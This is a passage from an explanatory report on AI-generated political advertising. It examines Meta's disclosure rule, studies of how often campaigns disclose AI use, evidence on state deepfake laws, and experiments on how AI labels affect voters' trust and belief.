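Of the 164 ads, 69% had no disclaimer about AI, and these accounted for 78% of the spending. This is the closest there is to a disclosure rate for American political ads, but it doesn't measure compliance with Meta's rule. The project combines broadcast television, streaming television and digital ads. It also appears to look for a disclaimer in the ad itself, whereas Meta adds its own notice, so an advertiser could obey Meta's rule and still be counted as not disclosing. Some of the ads, such as obvious cartoons, may fall outside the rule. Ads with a disclaimer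 are easier to find, though, so the true share of AI ads without one is probably higher than 69%.

Even ads that disclose their use of AI may do so late. Dale Leal describes an ad from the Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, that shows his opponent, James Talarico, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis at a desk. Talarico had made the remarks in the ad in the past, but the scene is invented. A notice that AI generated some of the video appears 20 seconds in. Meta's disclosure rule would cover this ad if it ran on Meta.

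### What 12,977 candidates published

The largest study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), began with 12,977 candidates for US federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025. It used text and images from campaign websites, X posts and archived emails, and could score about 7,100 of the candidates for generative AI content. It does not cover Meta ads or any video, so it would miss most deepfakes.

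A commercial detector, Pangram, flagged 7.6% of nearly 30,000 text samples as wholly or partly AI-written, and an OpenAI model flagged 6.1% of about 104,600 images. The researchers found one website with a notice that it contained AI content. In a sample of 505 X posts with flagged images, they found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform.

The image results are weaker than they look. In a test on 340 images that an earlier study had labelled, half of them AI-made, the model wrongly flagged real pictures in 5.2% of the whole sample, or about one in ten of the real ones. A model with that error rate would flag more than 6.1% of a collection that contained no AI images. The earlier labels were imperfect, so the true error rate may be lower, but some of the 505 posts probably had nothing to disclose. The text result is more reliable, because independent evaluations have found that Pangram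 has a low rate of false alarms, but Meta's disclosure rule does not cover text.

The paper also reports that AI content rose between 2024 and 2025 for state legislative and US House candidates, and between 2023 and 2024 for mayoral candidates. The rise was steepest among House candidates, whose average score on a scale from 0 to 1 went from 0.062 to 0.135. But only 12 House candidates ran in 2025, all in special elections. The rise among candidates for state lower houses, from 0.057 to 0.076, is more believable because it is based on hundreds of people.

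### Whether state laws change what campaigns do

Twenty-six US states enacted laws between 2019 and 2025 that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require its disclosure. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether candidates covered by such laws used less AI. They report in their abstract that these candidates do not produce measurably less AI content than others, but write in their introduction that the candidates produce modestly less in federal races.

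Both statements come from the same analysis, which compares candidates in a state before and after its law took effect, while allowing for national changes from year to year. Across all offices, the difference was -0.018 (95% confidence interval -0.059 to 0.023), so it could easily be zero. Neither state nor municipal candidates showed a clear difference when analyzed separately. Federal candidates in states with a law in effect scored 0.035 lower (interval -0.064 to -0.005).

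A gap of 0.035 is large compared with an average House score of 0.062, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Nearly all the federal candidates in the dataset ran in 2024. It lists only six House candidates for 2023 and 12 for 2025, which leaves very few people for comparing the same state before and after its law. In a separate regression in the paper, which does not rely on before-and-after changes, the difference had the opposite sign. Candidates under disclosure laws scored 0.003 higher than those under no law, and candidates under bans scored 0.009 higher. The authors write that the differences are not evidence that the laws caused anything.

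The study also measures all AI content, while most of the laws regulate only "materially deceptive" material. A law could stop every deepfake in a state without changing how many candidates use a chatbot to write their websites. So the overall result gives no reason to think the laws reduce campaigns' use of AI in general, and it doesn't show whether they reduce deception.

### The disclosure rule and the tool bar

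These sources show that some political advertisers on Meta disclosed their use of AI, that others ran undisclosed deepfakes of real politicians, and that Meta approved some of those deepfake ads. In the best-documented case, Meta later acted under a different policy. The sources do not show what share of advertisers complied, or whether that share has changed since 2024. The studies that found the lowest disclosure rates mostly cover organic posts, websites and X, where Meta's rule for ads does not apply. None of them tests the automated detection that Meta introduced in June 2026.

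These studies provide even less evidence about the effect of the tool bar. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to compare political advertisers who had Meta's generative AI ad tools with similar ones who did not. Meta announced the bar for all political advertisers a month after it launched the tools, which left no obvious comparison group and almost no time before the bar to study. The researchers also usually could not tell which program had made an ad. When they could, as with Identity and Democracy's ads and Ekō's own test ads, the program was a third-party tool, which the bar did not affect.

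The absence of fakes made with Meta's ad tools is therefore hard to interpret. The bar may have prevented them, or campaigns may never have wanted to use those tools to make fakes. Clegg said that in the month before the 2024 US election, Meta rejected 590,000 requests to generate pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates, which suggests that people did want political images from the company. But those requests went to Imagine, its image generator for the public, and Clegg did not say whether any came from advertisers.

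## What experiments show about AI labels on political ads

Experiments can test whether a label helps the voters who see it, because they choose at random who sees the label. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the label is the cause. Counts of ads can't show this, because campaigns that disclose AI may differ in many other ways from campaigns that don't. Most experiments so far have found that labels make people more sceptical, but people often miss the label, and the scepticism extends to true claims and to candidates who did nothing deceptive.

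### Two state disclaimers on invented ads

In 2024 Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested the disclaimers that two US states require. Brennen described the experiment in an interview with McCarty Carino (2024), *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*. Each participant saw two ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races in real districts. Some candidates appeared to be Republicans, some Democrats, and some had no clear party.

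Some ads carried Michigan's label, which describes the video as "manipulated by technical means" and warns that it shows speech or conduct "that did not occur". Others carried Florida's, which describes the video as "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". The rest had no label. Participants then rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the ad was, and said whether they would share, like or flag it on social media.

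Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that, in a sample of a thousand people, participants found candidates who used the labels less trustworthy and less appealing, and were more willing to flag or report their ads. Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small" but gave no figures in the interview. He thought this was partly because many viewers never noticed the labels. As many as 37% of participants did not recall any language about AI. That figure may overstate how many missed the label, since Michigan's wording does not mention AI and someone could read it carefully without recalling any such language.

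In attack ads, the label lowered opinions of the candidate who made the attack but did not change opinions of the target. The second result is a problem if the purpose of a label is to undo the damage from a fake.

Participants gave lower ratings to candidates of their own party and candidates with no party when the ads carried AI labels, but not necessarily to those of the other party. Brennen's team had predicted the opposite. He later suggested that people already rated the other party's candidates so low that their ratings had little room to fall. This is plausible, but the experiment divided a thousand people among three label conditions and three kinds of candidate, so the party difference needs to be replicated. If it holds, it matters to campaigns because, Brennen argues, ads do more to raise money and turnout among a candidate's own supporters than to win over opponents.

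### A penalty without any AI

A second experiment separated the effect of the label from the effect of the AI content. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate. One used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions, and the other used the same script but no AI. Different groups watched each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

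Viewers' approval fell sharply when the AI notice appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. From then on, viewers paid closer attention to the ad and trusted it less. A notice in large type measurably reduced trust, while many viewers missed the notice in small type.

Consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers do harm, but the experiment's design is sensible. The disclaimer's wording is weaker, because viewers who read that an ad was "manipulated or generated" may be reacting to the word "manipulated". A neutral notice might hurt the candidate less.

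### Labels like Meta's on social media posts

Platform labels are usually shorter and milder than state disclaimers. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans that tested several labels, modelled partly on those platforms already used. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabelled or with a small banner below it. One of the researchers later took a job at Meta.

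In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile. The label "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, nearly twice as much. The AI label had no clear effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

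Participants in the second experiment also found a label reading "edited or digitally altered" less helpful for understanding how someone had made the image than one that named AI. Brennen similarly found at New York University that people who read the Michigan label tended to guess that the ad's makers had used video editing. Meta's 2024 notice, "Digitally created", probably left many readers with the same impression. Meta's current AI info label is clearer on this point.

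In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (April 2025), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested labels in a setting closer to what users see on Meta's platforms. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 imitation Instagram posts, mostly about politics, six with real photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label "AI-generated" reduced people's confidence that the event had happened by 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. The label "Misleading" had almost exactly the same effect, but its small print also mentioned AI, so the experiment could not cleanly separate the effect of calling an image misleading from that of saying AI was involved.

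Labels seem to do less when an ad makes an argument than when it shows a fake event. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans written messages about public policies. Nearly everyone who was told that AI had written the message believed the label, but it did not make the message less persuasive. This makes sense because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, while a fake photograph is worthless as evidence once people know it is fake.

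### What happens to posts without a label

If some AI images carry labels, people may assume that unlabeled images are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. This would matter a great deal for a rule that dishonest advertisers can ignore, because each honest disclosure would make the undisclosed fakes more believable.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher on the same scale, about a fifth of the size of the label's direct effect. The increase seems to have been mostly for real photographs, which is harmless or even good. The estimated increase for unlabelled AI images was 0.011, but the true effect could easily be zero, and the study was too small to tell with confidence whether the effect differed between real and AI images.

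Larger experiments have not settled the matter. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants who judged political news posts, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found almost no overall effect and traced this to two effects that cancelled out: labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic, but also made people more suspicious in general. The risk that labels make unlabelled content more credible is therefore real but probably small.

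The two papers' findings on belief also differ. In the first, labels made people less likely to believe a post even when its claim was true. In the second, labels changed people's beliefs about how an image was made but not about whether it was truthful.

### How voters judge campaigns that use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) studied what voters object to, using descriptions of AI use instead of labels. In April 2024 they asked 1,199 Americans about 15 ways in which campaigns use AI. Of those who answered, 72% were worried by deepfakes that attack an opponent, 63% by AI writing, 56% by harmless deepfakes and 50% by using AI to allocate campaign resources. Voters distinguished deception from routine campaign work, but they were uneasy about nearly all the uses.

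The researchers then tested whether deception reduces support for a party. They recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, and told some of them about deceptive AI use by candidates of one party or the other. Democrats and Republicans considered the deception a worse breach of campaign norms when their own side was responsible. But no group, including independents, significantly lowered its rating of the party involved.

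This experiment and the New York University one measured different things, although their results seem to conflict. People have held opinions about the Democratic and Republican parties for years, and a paragraph about AI is unlikely to change them. An invented county candidate has no reputation, so a label is a large part of what a voter knows. Real candidates for minor offices are probably closer to the invented candidate, and presidential candidates to the parties.

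People directed their anger about deceptive AI at the technology instead. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about deceptive campaign uses supported a complete halt to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. Much of the backlash against a campaign that deceives voters with AI may therefore fall on everyone else who uses the technology.

### Why Meta's label probably does less

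These experiments probably overstate the effect of Meta's label, because participants had to look at the ad or post and the label was on the same screen. Even so, some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had missed the banner at first. Meta normally puts its label in the "About this ad" panel, where many voters will probably never see it.

The experiments also measured reactions to one or a few labels, usually within minutes. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that labels may have less effect as people see more of them. They ran their surveys in late 2023, and the effect could also change as AI becomes more familiar. In the consultants' study, viewers who knew the technology well were less likely to lose trust when they saw the notice.

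### The incentive not to disclose

If a label reduces support for a candidate, it puts honest campaigns at a disadvantage to dishonest ones. Suppose a campaign values each supporter at $20 and expects a visible AI label to lose it 100 supporters, so that disclosure costs it $2,000. Suppose also that an undisclosed ad has a 5% chance of being caught, and that getting caught would cost $10,000 in lost advertising time and bad press. Hiding the AI then costs $500 on average, so the campaign saves $1,500 by breaking the rule. These numbers are invented, but a campaign gains from hiding its use of AI whenever the label would cost it more than the chance of being caught multiplied by the cost of being caught.

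Better detection can give campaigns a reason to disclose their use of AI. In this example, disclosing becomes the better choice once the chance of being caught rises above 20%. Automated detection can be even more effective when it works, because if Meta finds the AI and adds the label itself, the campaign loses the 100 supporters anyway and gains nothing by hiding it.

Higher penalties can have the same effect, but current ones are low. Michigan's fine for failing to disclose is at most $250 for a first offence and $1,000 for later ones, according to Bridge Michigan. Even if the state caught every offender, a $250 fine would not outweigh a label that costs $2,000. Gueorguieva and colleagues add that state election boards often lack the technical capacity to monitor new technology, and that a lack of lawsuits has left it unclear which uses of AI the state laws cover. They suggest making campaigns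 report their spending on AI to help investigators find it, though free tools would not appear in those reports.

Bad publicity might deter campaigns more than fines do. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing AI use from the start made a public health message less credible but protected the reputation of the institution behind it. When people learned about the AI only later, they lost trust in the source. But a health agency depends on that trust more than a party does, and the parties in Jungherr and colleagues' experiment lost almost nothing when people learned of their deception. The threat of exposure is probably strongest for little-known candidates, whom journalists watch least.

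Professional norms do a little to discourage undisclosed AI ads. In a 2026 survey of consultants, 20% of Republicans, 11% of Democrats and 6% of nonpartisans thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without disclosing it, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). A campaign can also avoid the problem by filming a real scene.

Meta's hidden label makes disclosure much cheaper for campaigns. If only 5% of viewers opened the panel, the campaign in the example would lose five supporters instead of 100. Disclosure would then cost $100, less than the $500 expected cost of hiding its use of AI, but the label would inform only that 5% of viewers. A more prominent label would inform more voters but also give campaigns more reason to hide their use of AI, so it would make sense only if Meta also improved detection.

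### Whether to target AI or deception

Brennen has long argued that rules about AI have the wrong target. In *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, Perault and Brennen (2023) wrote that policy should target electoral harms rather than technologies, because it makes little difference whether someone made a deceptive picture with AI or Photoshop. They called on Congress and the states to outlaw voter suppression, and on governments to fund the enforcement of civil rights law and provide more accurate information in local races.

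In *The new political ad machine*, Brennen and Perault (2024) concluded from earlier research that people often overstate how much political ads and online misinformation change minds, and that disclaimers were unlikely to reduce the risks much. They thought ads mattered most in small races, where voters know little about the candidates and few people are checking. Brennen told Jackson (2026) during the midterm campaign that, with deceptive content, "it shouldn't matter if it's AI-generated or Photoshop-generated or an actor". Meta instead narrowed its disclosure rule that year to cover only third-party generative AI.

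The opposing view is that voters are entitled to know when a campaign shows them synthetic media, even if it is harmless. A voter may reasonably care whether the cheering crowd in an ad exists, or may dislike candidates who use AI. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people, 74% wanted campaigns always to disclose AI in their messages and only 8% wanted disclosure limited to misleading content. Participants in the New York University experiment also liked deception-only labels least, although most states with labelling laws had chosen them. Some consultants also favour disclosure, including one quoted in Deseret News' *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, who said it must become the norm.

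Experiments cannot settle whether voters have this right, but they do show the drawbacks of honouring it. A label on a harmless ad may lead people to doubt a true claim or think less of a candidate who deceived nobody. These findings support Brennen and Perault's doubts about blanket disclaimers, but they don't show that the pair's alternatives would work, since none of the experiments tested a voter-suppression law or large amounts of accurate local information.

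A rule against deception is also harder to apply, because an advertiser usually knows whether it used AI, but someone else has to judge whether the result misleads. If Meta were willing to make that judgment, it could use a label that mentions AI and warns that the image could mislead. A label of this kind reduced belief in misleading posts by 0.34 standard deviations in Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment.
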